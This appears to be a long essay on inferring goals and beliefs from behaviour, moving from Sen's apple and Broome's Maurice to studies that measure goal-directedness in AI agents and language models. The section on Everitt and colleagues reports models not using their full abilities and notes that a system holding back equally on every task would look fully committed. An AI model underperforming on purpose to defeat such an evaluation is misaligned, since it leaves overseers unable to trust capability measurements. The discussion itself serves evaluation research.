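A guest takes an apple when two are left in the bowl, but takes nothing when only one is left. If an observer lists her options as an apple or nothing, she breaks the rule Samuelson started from, because she chooses each option when she could have had the other. No utility function over those options fits both choices, yet hardly anyone would call her inconsistent. She prefers an apple to nothing, but prefers nothing to the last apple. The observer made her look inconsistent by listing both kinds of apple as one outcome.

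Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, an economist who looks only at choices cannot apply the consistency test that is supposed to give revealed preference theory its content.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples with the same pattern of choices. A distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he accepts. Had the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. He would have done so because of what he inferred from the offer about the sort of house it was, not because of manners. He would then have expected going to tea to lead to an outcome he likes less than staying at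 home. His ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, and only his beliefs differ.

The observer would therefore correct the outcomes in her notes on the guest and the beliefs in her notes on the man. She cannot tell from their choices which correction to make. Perhaps the guest left the last apple because she thought everyone else had rejected it.

Bossert and Suzumura propose a way to explain the guest's choices without splitting any outcomes. They list what a norm forbids people to choose from each set, and require only that the guest choose the best of what is left. The norm forbids taking y from {x, y}, so she can prefer an apple to nothing throughout. They show how to adapt the axioms of revealed preference to fit, but they put almost no restrictions on the norms. An observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the agent did not take, and any behaviour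 would then meet the requirement. The observer therefore needs independent evidence of the norm, such as what people at that table say about manners.

### Broome's dilemma

The philosopher John Broome made this worry general with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If we treat these as two outcomes, the circle becomes a ranking:

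home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Unfortunately, adding "when the alternative was such-and-such" to every outcome removes any conflict, just as adding the time of each swap did for Bales's trader. Transitivity then rules nothing out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. If the observer describes outcomes coarsely, she judges reasonable people such as Maurice and Sen's guest inconsistent, but if she describes them this finely, she judges everybody consistent, including the person who pays to go round a money pump.

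Broome suggested two solutions. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let the observer divide outcomes as finely as she likes, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when it would not be rational to care about the difference.

The proposal to limit which outcomes count as different works well for the apple, since taking the last one deprives somebody else. It is harder to apply to Allais's gambles. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel worse than someone who wins nothing after choosing between two risky gambles. Whether the usual choices are rational depends on whether it is rational to care about that difference, and people who disagree about the choices will probably disagree about this too.

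The proposal also makes the observer's standards part of her evidence. Suppose the alchemist will pay a penny to swap a bar of lead for an identical bar that the merchant dug up by moonlight. If he thinks moonlit lead turns to gold more easily, she can record that belief. But if he just likes moonlit lead, and she considers that an irrational thing to care about, she has to list both bars as "a bar of lead", and her description has him paying a penny for nothing. Under the requirement of indifference, she could list the bars separately, record that he prefers one, and criticise him afterwards. This is more useful to someone who wants to know what he wants, though Broome was asking what rationality requires.

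He directed the argument at followers of Hume, who think that any preferences are rational if they are consistent with each other. He argued that they cannot accept either of his proposals, so their consistency requirement rules out no preferences. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes that a description already captures what matters to the agent, so it cannot be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. We need a separate theory of how agents represent their choices to do that.

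Could we simply ask Maurice? James Dreier suggested asking how he ranks mountaineering against staying home instead of going to Rome. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he must prefer staying home if his explanation is right. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. Rome makes her homesick, but only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would fail Dreier's test, since she likes mountaineering better than being at home, but her choices make sense once we split Rome:

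Rome instead of mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome instead of home.

An observer who saw only the circle would not know whether to split "home" or "Rome". She can find out by asking people why they chose as they did, but then she is relying on more than their choices.

### What a taste for flexibility reveals

Some economists have tried to derive the agent's own list of states from its choices. In 1979 David Kreps considered someone who chooses a menu now and will choose a dish from it on a night several months away. If she knew exactly what she would want that night, a menu with fish and lamb would be worth no more to her than a menu with only her favourite of the two. So if she prefers the longer menu both to fish alone and to lamb alone, she must think that she might want either. Kreps proved that, under mild conditions, she acts as if she valued each menu at

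V(menu) = Σₛ (the highest U(b, s) of any dish b on the menu),

where each s is a subjective state, meaning a way her preferences might turn out. The observer does not have to list these states in advance.

However, different sets of states can fit the same choices. Suppose there are three dishes, and she always prefers a longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Here are two descriptions of the moods she might be in:

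| | Fish, lamb, pie (first description) | Fish, lamb, pie (second description) |
|---|---|---|
| Mood 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Mood 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Mood 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 on the first description, and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Both give the right ranking, although in the first she never cares about more than one dish, and in the second she always ranks all three.

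Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, she might have a menu that offers either fish or a coin toss between lamb and pie, and be asked whether she would like to add a coin toss between fish and pie. On the first description, adding it leaves the menu's value at 2, because in every mood something already on the menu is at least as good. On the second, adding it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because in mood 3 the new coin toss is worth 1.5 and everything else is worth 1. The observer can therefore learn from her answer which description is wrong.

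Dekel, Lipman and colleagues concluded that a person's choices between menus of lotteries determine her subjective states essentially uniquely. The result assumes that she will choose between lotteries by expected utility whatever mood she is in, and that she does not value adding the option of tossing a coin between things already on the menu. In 2007 they published a correction because two of the three versions of the theory needed stronger axioms.

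The method could reveal things that the alchemist's daily routine conceals. If he pays every year for a market stall he never uses, he seems to envisage a state in which he would rather sell lead than heat it. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a shorter menu. If he leaves his purse with his brother on Saturdays to keep himself out of the tavern, that is some evidence that he himself regards going there as a lapse. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may also limit their options for strategic reasons or to avoid thinking through a long list.

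These states are only preferences he might later have. The observer could learn that he might one day want the stall, but not whether he expects to fail, to grow old or to find that lead has become expensive. She also could not tell how likely he thinks this is, because a state that is twice as likely and matters half as much adds the same amount to the sum. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, separate likelihood from importance by also observing what people later choose from their menus. Their method requires the agent to anticipate those later choices correctly.

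### Choices as instructions

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, treat options as short programs built from simple actions and yes-or-no tests, because real options do not come with a list of states. People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "if the broker recommends IBM, buy it, otherwise buy Google". Similarly, the alchemist might follow the instruction "if the metal resists acid, stop, otherwise heat it again".

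They prove that if someone's preferences between such programs satisfy certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the preferences maximise expected utility. They derive the states and outcomes from the preferences, as Savage derives the probabilities and utilities.

The main axiom is called cancellation. Suppose the alchemist ranks "heat the lead" at least as high as "heat it if the merchant is in town, otherwise sell it". These programs differ only when the merchant is away, so he must think heating is at least as good as selling in that case. The programs "sell the lead if the merchant is in town, otherwise heat it" and "sell the lead" also differ only when the merchant is away, so he should rank the first at least as high as the second. Cancellation extends this reasoning to longer lists of programs. Some preferences violate the axiom, so the theory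 does rule some out.

It also allows for people who respond to how a choice is worded. In a well-known experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others how many would have died:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, one year, five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
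| Dead after treatment, one year, five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |
| Chose it when told who lives | 82% | 18% |
| Chose it when told who dies | 56% | 44% |

The experimenters regard "90 live" and "10 die" as descriptions of the same event. Blume and colleagues treat them as two tests, which a person may or may not recognise as equivalent. They represent what a person takes for granted as a set of axioms about the tests, which they call his theory. Someone whose theory includes "90 live if and only if 10 die" must be indifferent between programs that differ only in that wording, but someone whose theory lacks this axiom can choose differently in the two versions and still satisfy cancellation.

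This is probably the best way to describe the people in the experiment. It also lets the observer represent the difference between the alchemist's picture and her own. She may regard "this is gold" and "the atoms of this have 79 protons" as the same test, but he can't, because he has never heard of protons.

The observer still has to choose the words that describe the situation. Blume and colleagues assume a fixed list of tests, as Savage assumed a fixed list of states. If her list has no test for gold, she cannot write down the instruction the agent is following. Cancellation also depends on which theory she attributes to him. Blume and colleagues do relax another of Savage's assumptions by letting the agent leave some pairs of programs unranked, but representing him may then require more than one set of probabilities or utilities.

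### Does an agent care only about its own picture?

An agent chooses by its own picture of the world, but its goals need not be about that picture. The alchemist can want to make gold, and not only to believe that he has made it. Peter de Blanc explains why in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. Someone who compares plans has to imagine, in his own mind, the future that each would lead to. But he can judge an imagined future by anything in it, such as how many people are alive, and not only by what he would be feeling.

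A woman who leaves her house to her daughter in her will wants her daughter to have the house, not just to believe that her daughter will get it. To explain why she made the will, an observer has to include what happens to the house among the outcomes. Her own view of the situation matters because it shows what she expected the will to achieve.

### The patient who takes a second drug

An agent's picture of its situation also includes beliefs about cause and effect, and these can matter even if the observer knows exactly what the agent wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to cure as many patients as possible. It has correctly learned the effects of both, and the observer has seen the same data. Can she predict what it will do with patients who also take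 a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level?

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart, and that blood pressure is either at level 0 or at level 1. The second drug sets it to level 1 for everyone. The AI might have either of two world models:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Cured by | With second drug, model 1 | With second drug, model 2 |
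|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient. A cures 40% and B cures 60%, so the AI uses B. With the second drug, model 1 implies that B cures 80% and A only 20%, while model 2 implies that A cures 80% and B only 40%. Two AIs that have behaved identically so far would then act differently, with the one that has model 1 continuing to use B and the one that has model 2 switching to A.

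The data still tell the observer something. Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They make up 40% of patients. B cures all of them and A cures half, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. About the other 60% the AI could believe anything, from A curing all of them and B none to the reverse. If Δ is how far the AI believes B's cure rate exceeds A's, then

0.2 − 0.6 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.2 + 0.6, so −0.4 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.8.

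Bellot and colleagues state this as two lower bounds. B's advantage over A is at least −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's advantage had a lower bound above zero. To rule out A here, she would need B's lead among the patients already at level 1 to be larger than the share of patients not at level 1. Predictions are therefore easier when the new situation was already common in the old one. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the bounds further.

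They get looser if she knows less:

| What the observer assumes | B's advantage is at least | A's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has learned the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The probabilities it has learned may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is cured | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

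In the last row, the bounds are no tighter than they would be with no data. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any AI and any amount of data. If the AI learns that a mechanism has changed but not how it changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

They also prove that an observer can never infer from behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, on one common definition of fairness. By this definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group, such as another sex. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of the women who get it. The AI might believe that none of these women would have recovered if they had been men, or that all of them would, so the change it expects in their recovery rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. We can never conclude that the AI thinks it is being unfair, because the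 range always includes zero, or that it thinks it is even close to fair, because the range is always one unit wide.

She can do a little better with harm. By their definition, a treatment harms a patient if he would have done better with the alternative. A cures 40% of patients and B fails to cure 40%, so from the cure rates alone, the AI could believe that B harms between 0% and 40% of its patients.

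These are worst cases, because the observer assumes nothing about which world models are likely and so has to consider every one that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten under modest assumptions about what causes what. A doctor who knew why blood pressure affects recovery might dismiss model 2, but she would then be relying on her own picture of the disease and assuming that the AI shares it.

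### Recovering a world model from success

Richens and Everitt had earlier proved a more encouraging theorem, which Levine explains. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, but she can now change the agent's environment and watch how it responds. She can fix a variable, alter it by some rule, or hide some of what the agent normally observes, and she tells the agent what she has done. The agent's regret is how much less utility its policy achieves in the changed environment than the best policy would. If its regret is always small, she can work out an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its utility, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact.

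The proof makes repeated use of switching points like the one in Levine's example of the two treatments. If A works only on patients with the condition and B only on patients without it, and the agent switches from B to A when a quarter of the patients have the condition, the two must then look equally good to it:

0.25 × (A's success rate) = 0.75 × (B's success rate).

It must therefore believe that A is three times as effective on A's patients as B is on B's. Each switch gives the observer another equation, and with enough equations she can solve for all the probabilities. Exceptions, such as exact ties, are vanishingly rare. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the variables the utility depends on, which excludes long chains of consequences.

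This is consistent with the result about the medical AI. In that case the observer had data from one environment and wanted to predict behaviour in another, whereas here she has watched the agent do well in all of them. To use the theorem on the medical AI, she would have to give patients the second drug and see what the AI did, which is what she was trying to predict.

The theorem also cannot reveal an agent's mistaken model of its environment. Regret depends on what the best policy would really have achieved, so an agent with low regret everywhere must be right about how its environment works. The alchemist would have high regret, since he heats lead when he could have sold it. The observer could still use his switching points to measure his false beliefs if she knew that he wanted gold and chose sensibly given those beliefs. But the theorem would not guarantee her a complete model, and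 she still could not infer both his goal and his model from behaviour alone.

In a later paper with David Abel, Richens and Everitt showed that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the way its actions change its environment can be worked out from its policy. For goals that chain n steps together, the error in each estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail. Levine also asks whose variables a recovered model is expressed in. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other. Where those conditions do not hold, an observer might predict an agent perfectly and still divide up the world differently from the agent.

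### Judging a language model by its own map

Researchers can look for an AI's picture of its situation inside the system instead of inferring it from the AI's choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes. The model could see the whole map, so a program could calculate the best moves. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

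A bad move might mean that the model was not trying to reach the goal, or that it was wrong about where things were. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues recorded the activity inside the network just before it began to reason about its move. They trained a second, much smaller network to work out from this activity whether the model took each square to be itself, the goal, a wall or open floor. The decoded maps were right about roughly 70% of squares. They usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but were poor at locating walls.

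They then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Width of grid | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
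| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves were correct according to its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An observer who judged the model only by the true grid would have underestimated how consistently it pursued the goal.

The evidence is weaker than that average suggests. At every size, the true grid accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the true grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as best, so some improvement was to be expected. Some mistakes would also match the decoded map by chance,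 because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is best. In the densest mazes, only 37.4% of mistakes matched it.

The researchers also have not shown that the model uses the map they decoded from its internal activity when it chooses a move. They altered that activity as if the model or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect.

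Even with a perfect map, the observer would have to decide what counts as an outcome. In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues put a key on the grid but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They treated reaching the goal with or without the key as the same outcome, so they counted a detour to the key as a mistake. If the model's goals include having the key, the detour was no more a mistake than Sen's guest's decision to leave the last apple.

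## Can an observer tell a feasible goal from an impossible one?

An observer who infers goals from choices will tend to find goals that the agent achieves. The alchemist can heat his lead or sell it. In fact heating it yields hot lead and selling it yields coins, so when he lights the furnace she learns that

u(hot lead) ≥ u(coins).

Every utility function that satisfies this inequality fits his choice. He can't fall short by any of them, because she picked the function to make his choice the best one available. Gold doesn't appear in the inequality because neither option yields any, so the function would fit equally well whether she gave gold a utility of 1,000 or −1,000.

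Gold affects his choice only through his beliefs. If he thinks heat has a probability p of turning lead into gold, and he maximises expected utility, then lighting the furnace shows that

p × u(gold) + (1 − p) × u(hot lead) ≥ u(coins).

At p = 0.2, his choice is some evidence of how much he values gold. At p = 0, which is the observer's own estimate, the term for gold is zero, which leaves the first inequality. She will therefore miss an impossible goal if she uses her own probabilities instead of his.

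She might instead ask what he would choose if the furnace could produce gold, but nobody can give him that choice. John Broome discussed a more extreme case, which he called non-practical preferences. Maurice may prefer staying at home when he could have gone to Rome over staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He can never choose between these, because each includes a different alternative he turned down. Someone who thinks preferences are just actual or possible choices would have to say that Maurice has no such preference.

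The alchemist's case is easier, because he can believe someone has offered him the impossible thing. If a swindler sells him "lead that turns to gold at red heat", the price he pays is evidence of what he wants. Nobody could trick Maurice this way, because Maurice would have to believe he was in two different situations at once.

### Wishing, choosing and trying

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished choosing from wishing. We can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but someone who said he had chosen something impossible would seem silly. Aristotle thought we choose only what we think our own efforts could bring about. The alchemist meets this condition, because he thinks his efforts could produce gold.

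Aristotle also held that we wish for ends and choose the means to them. For example, we wish to be healthy and choose to do what will make us healthy. In these terms, the alchemist wishes for gold and chooses to heat lead. An observer who records only the alchemist's choices will therefore miss his end.

A harder question is whether someone can aim at what he believes to be impossible. Thalberg discussed it in a 1962 article and again in "Can One Intend the Impossible?", a chapter of *Enigmas of Agency* (1972). According to *Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2021), the 1962 article counted as impossible both what conflicts with laws of nature that the agent believes in, such as flying by flapping one's hands, and what is beyond the agent's technical means, such as curing a disease that medicine can't yet treat. Thalberg's example was a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer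 while wrongly convinced that the swimmer has drowned.

Fred Adams denied that anyone can try to do what he believes impossible. If people could, he asked, what would make an action an attempt at one impossible thing and not another? Someone typing at a desk might then count as trying to fly across the Atlantic. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, replied with the example of a sedentary office worker whose friend insists that he can hit a softball more than 50 metres. The worker is sure that he can't, and to prove it he swings as hard as he can. The ball travels 55 metres. He is surely trying to hit it more than 50 metres, since that is the challenge. If he had merely held the bat out and the ball had bounced off it just as far, he would not have been trying to hit it that far.

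Ludwig explains the difference using the agent's "notional world", the world as the agent believes it to be. The mighty swing counts as trying because only a small change to the man's notional world would make it work. Making coffee doesn't count as trying to end world hunger, but sending $30 to UNICEF can, even if the donor has no hope of succeeding.

Someone who is trying to do something must usually take what he believes to be the most effective means. Ludwig imagines a lecturer who has half an hour to reach the campus and could easily drive there, but sets out on foot. This suggests that he is trying to be late while appearing to hurry. An observer can look for this choice of means even when every available means is hopeless, because some come closer to working than others.

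In their first experiment, Buckwalter and his colleagues asked 540 American adults to read about someone, such as a soldier facing torture, who says he will do something that he believes is either possible or impossible. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether he intends to do it. The average was 6.32 when he believed it possible and 5.25 when he believed it impossible, still well above the midpoint.

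The answers depended on the wording. When participants could say only that a physicist does or does not intend to solve a proof she believes impossible, 94% said that she does. When the alternative was that she is "only telling herself she intends" to, 46% said that she really does. In a further experiment, Buckwalter and colleagues added that she had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and the figure rose to 82%. This shows that people treat sacrificing other work as evidence of a goal even when they are told that the agent expects to fail, though it doesn't prove that impossible intentions exist.

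### The cat at the empty mousehole

The early control theorists had trouble explaining failure of any kind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that a goal is a correlation with some other object. On that view, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole has no goal, because there is no mouse for it to be correlated with. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this objection in 1959 and again in 1963. He added that an observer can't tell which missing object the cat is after, because it would crouch the same way if it were waiting for a bird.

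Later versions of the theory replaced correlation with two features of behaviour. A goal-directed system reaches the same outcome by different paths, and it compensates for disturbances within a certain range. But an observer can see these features only in a system that sometimes succeeds. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. One of his examples is a machine with badly adjusted feedback that overshoots its target every time and never recovers.

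One solution is to look at other things of the same kind. *Teleology*, a survey of theories of purpose and function, describes how Christopher Boorse uses this comparison to account for malfunction. A badly diseased heart can't pump blood, and neither can a wooden spoon, but only the heart is defective, because hearts typically pump blood and spoons don't. Similarly, we can say that the cat is after a mouse because cats at mouseholes often catch mice. This doesn't help with the alchemist, because no alchemist has ever made gold by heating lead.

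Another solution is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. For example, the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out of the hole. Tugby considers this the most obvious solution, but argues that the simplest versions either have counterexamples or become empty. An observer can test the cat by releasing a mouse one day and a bird the next. She can't make heat turn lead into gold, though she may be able to make the alchemist think it has.

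### A mouse behind glass

The same difficulty affects the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues, which measures how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it is pursuing a goal. They prove that the score is zero for any goal the system can't affect. To see why, put a sheet of glass in front of the cheese in their corridor. The mouse runs to the glass every time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, but now it misses the cheese whichever way it goes. The model's prediction is therefore

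P(towards the cheese) = e^−β / (e^−β + e^−β) = 1/2

for every value of β, which is no better than guessing. The observer gets a very different result if she tests for the goal of being near the cheese, which the mouse can achieve:

| Mouse | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being near it |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to cheese it can reach | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids cheese it could reach | 0.69 | 0.69 |
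| Always runs to cheese behind glass | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

An observer who picks the goal with the highest score will conclude that the mouse behind the glass likes to be near cheese, which is the same mistake as saying that the alchemist likes hot lead. The score for getting the cheese is also higher for a mouse that reliably avoids it than for one that can't reach it. Giving the score a sign would separate the mouse that seeks the cheese from the one that avoids it, but it would not help with the mouse behind the glass, which does exactly as well as chance.

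They treat the score as evidence for a goal, and point out that a low score does not show that the system lacks the goal. The mouse behind the glass illustrates this. An observer could also calculate its score in its notional world, the corridor as the mouse pictures it. If the mouse has not noticed the glass, it can reach the cheese in that world, and its score for getting the cheese is 0.69 again. But the observer would need to know what the mouse believes, which she can't tell from its movements alone.

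Rajcic and Søgaard give three more cases in which, they argue, we cannot distinguish random behaviour from the pursuit of a goal:

- A mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese.
- A stone craves cheese but can't move.
- A mouse is after a black hole, and will fall into it whichever way it goes.

They regard such cases as a sign that the measure is too permissive, since every strategy is optimal when none makes any difference. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' theorem may resolve the case of the stone. But they say that in the grid without cheese, a score of zero means only that all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese, because zero is the highest score any behaviour could get there.

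This seems partly right. An observer can't tell from the score whether a mouse is looking for cheese, but a mouse that is looking may still behave differently from one that isn't. It might check each corner once, avoid places it has already checked, and stop to sniff. This finds as little cheese as wandering does, so an observer who looks only at results will miss the difference. The stone is different because it does nothing that we could explain by its craving.

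For the black hole, Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how we set up the problem, such as whether the mouse's moves lead to different states with the same utility. On MacDermott and colleagues' definition, the score is zero in either version if the utility function rewards only ending up in the hole. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the definition uses the most random policy as its model of the mouse's behaviour. The score is therefore zero both for a goal the mouse can't achieve and for one it can't avoid achieving.

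### Not trying or not able?

Agents more often fail because they lack the skill than because the cheese is missing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort. They measured how well a language model did each part of a task, worked out how well it could do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with what it actually did. Their score is

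(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but the readings had a standard error of 10%. To find out how accurately a model could measure, Everitt and his colleagues also asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

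Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the model's score is

(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks.

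No model clearly used its full abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built its towers after measuring each block once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

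A model's score depended on more than its ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. The longer conversations did not fully explain why the models did worse on the larger tasks. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when left to do the whole task themselves.

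This is good evidence that most of the models had abilities they weren't using. But the estimate of what a model can do also comes from its behaviour. If the model in the example measured just as carelessly when measuring was its only task, the simulated builder would also average 16.2 cm, and the model would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task needs less motivation than a large one, and their results support this for the models they tested. However, a system that held back equally on every task would appear to be doing its best.

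A low score also applies only to the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops after one measurement could be pursuing brevity quite effectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this method could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, because it takes account of what the agent can do. But the stone's best possible performance is the same as its random performance, so its score is 0 divided by 0. The alchemist's score is also undefined if his task is to turn lead into gold by heating it, because he would make no gold whether he did his best or acted at random. An undefined score is better than a misleading one, but it doesn't show whether he is trying.

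### A thermostat at full power

The control theorists' disturbance test also fails when a system has no effort to spare. Take the thermostat from before, set to 20 °C, but give it a heater that can warm the room by at most 15 degrees:

| Outside | Heating adds | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 9.8 degrees | 19.8 °C |
| 0 °C | 15 degrees | 15 °C |
| −10 °C | 15 degrees | 5 °C |

When the outside temperature falls from 0 °C to −10 °C, the room cools by the full 10 degrees, as it would if nothing were controlling it. An observer who ran the test only on cold days would conclude that the thermostat wasn't controlling the temperature. A heater with its switch jammed on would give her the same readings.

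The observer can tell the two apart by making the goal easier to reach instead of harder. If the outside temperature rises to 10 °C, the thermostat reduces its heating and warms the room by only 9.8 degrees, while the jammed heater stays at full power and warms the room to 25 °C. But the help has to be large enough. At 4 °C outside, full power warms the room only to 19 °C, so the thermostat still behaves like the jammed heater.

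### Four explanations of the same furnace

The observer can help the alchemist by giving him gold. Suppose she has four hypotheses about why he lights the furnace every morning. He may want gold and believe that heat might produce it. He may just want to heat lead. He may be indifferent to everything and light the furnace from habit. Or he may want to avoid gold, in which case he heats lead because he knows that heating it never produces gold, and refuses to sell the lead because a buyer might pay him in gold coin.

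All four fit what he has done so far. They differ in what they predict if she intervenes:

| | She gives him gold | She convinces him that heating can't work | She makes him believe he has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants gold | Keeps it and may stop heating | Tries another method or gives up | Tests the metal and keeps it |
| Wants to heat lead | Sells it to buy lead and fuel | Carries on | Empties the furnace and loads more lead |
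| Indifferent | Leaves it where it is | Carries on | Carries on |
| Wants to avoid gold | Gets rid of it | Carries on | Stops heating |

The gift secures the outcome in advance, as in the test that Ward and colleagues proposed. Offering the gift identifies someone who wants to avoid gold, but it can miss someone who wants it. If the alchemist wants as much gold as possible, he will keep the gift and go on heating lead. He will also go on if he wants to have made gold himself. Either way, he may look like someone who enjoys heating lead and is glad of the money.

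Convincing him that heating can't work is a better test of these possibilities. A man who wants gold, or wants to have made it, would then have no reason to light the furnace, whereas the other three would carry on. But he may not be convinced. If he keeps heating lead after her demonstration, he may never have wanted gold, or he may think she made a mistake. She can check by offering him a bet, payable in silver, on whether the next batch will turn to gold. If he still accepts at the old odds, her demonstration did not change his mind.

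Like the man with the softball, the alchemist might also be convinced that his goal is impossible and keep trying, perhaps because his patron insists on one more attempt. By Ludwig's principle, he should use whatever method he thinks comes closest to working, such as the hottest fire he can make. A man who just likes heating lead has no reason to prefer a method that an alchemist would recommend.

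For the last test, the observer replaces the lead with gold while the man is asleep. She learns more from what he does with the metal than from whether he stops heating, because a man who wants gold may repeat the method now that he has reason to think it works. If he wants gold, he will test the metal with acid to find out whether it is gold, but if he only wants to believe that he has succeeded, he has a reason not to test it. A man who wants to avoid gold will put out the fire, because he had thought the furnace would not make any.

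None of these tests clearly distinguishes a love of heating lead from habit. The observer could raise the price of fuel and see how much the man will pay. Someone who wants to heat lead should pay more, up to a point, and someone who is indifferent has no reason to. But if his habit includes paying whatever fuel costs, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation, and she has to choose between them on other grounds.

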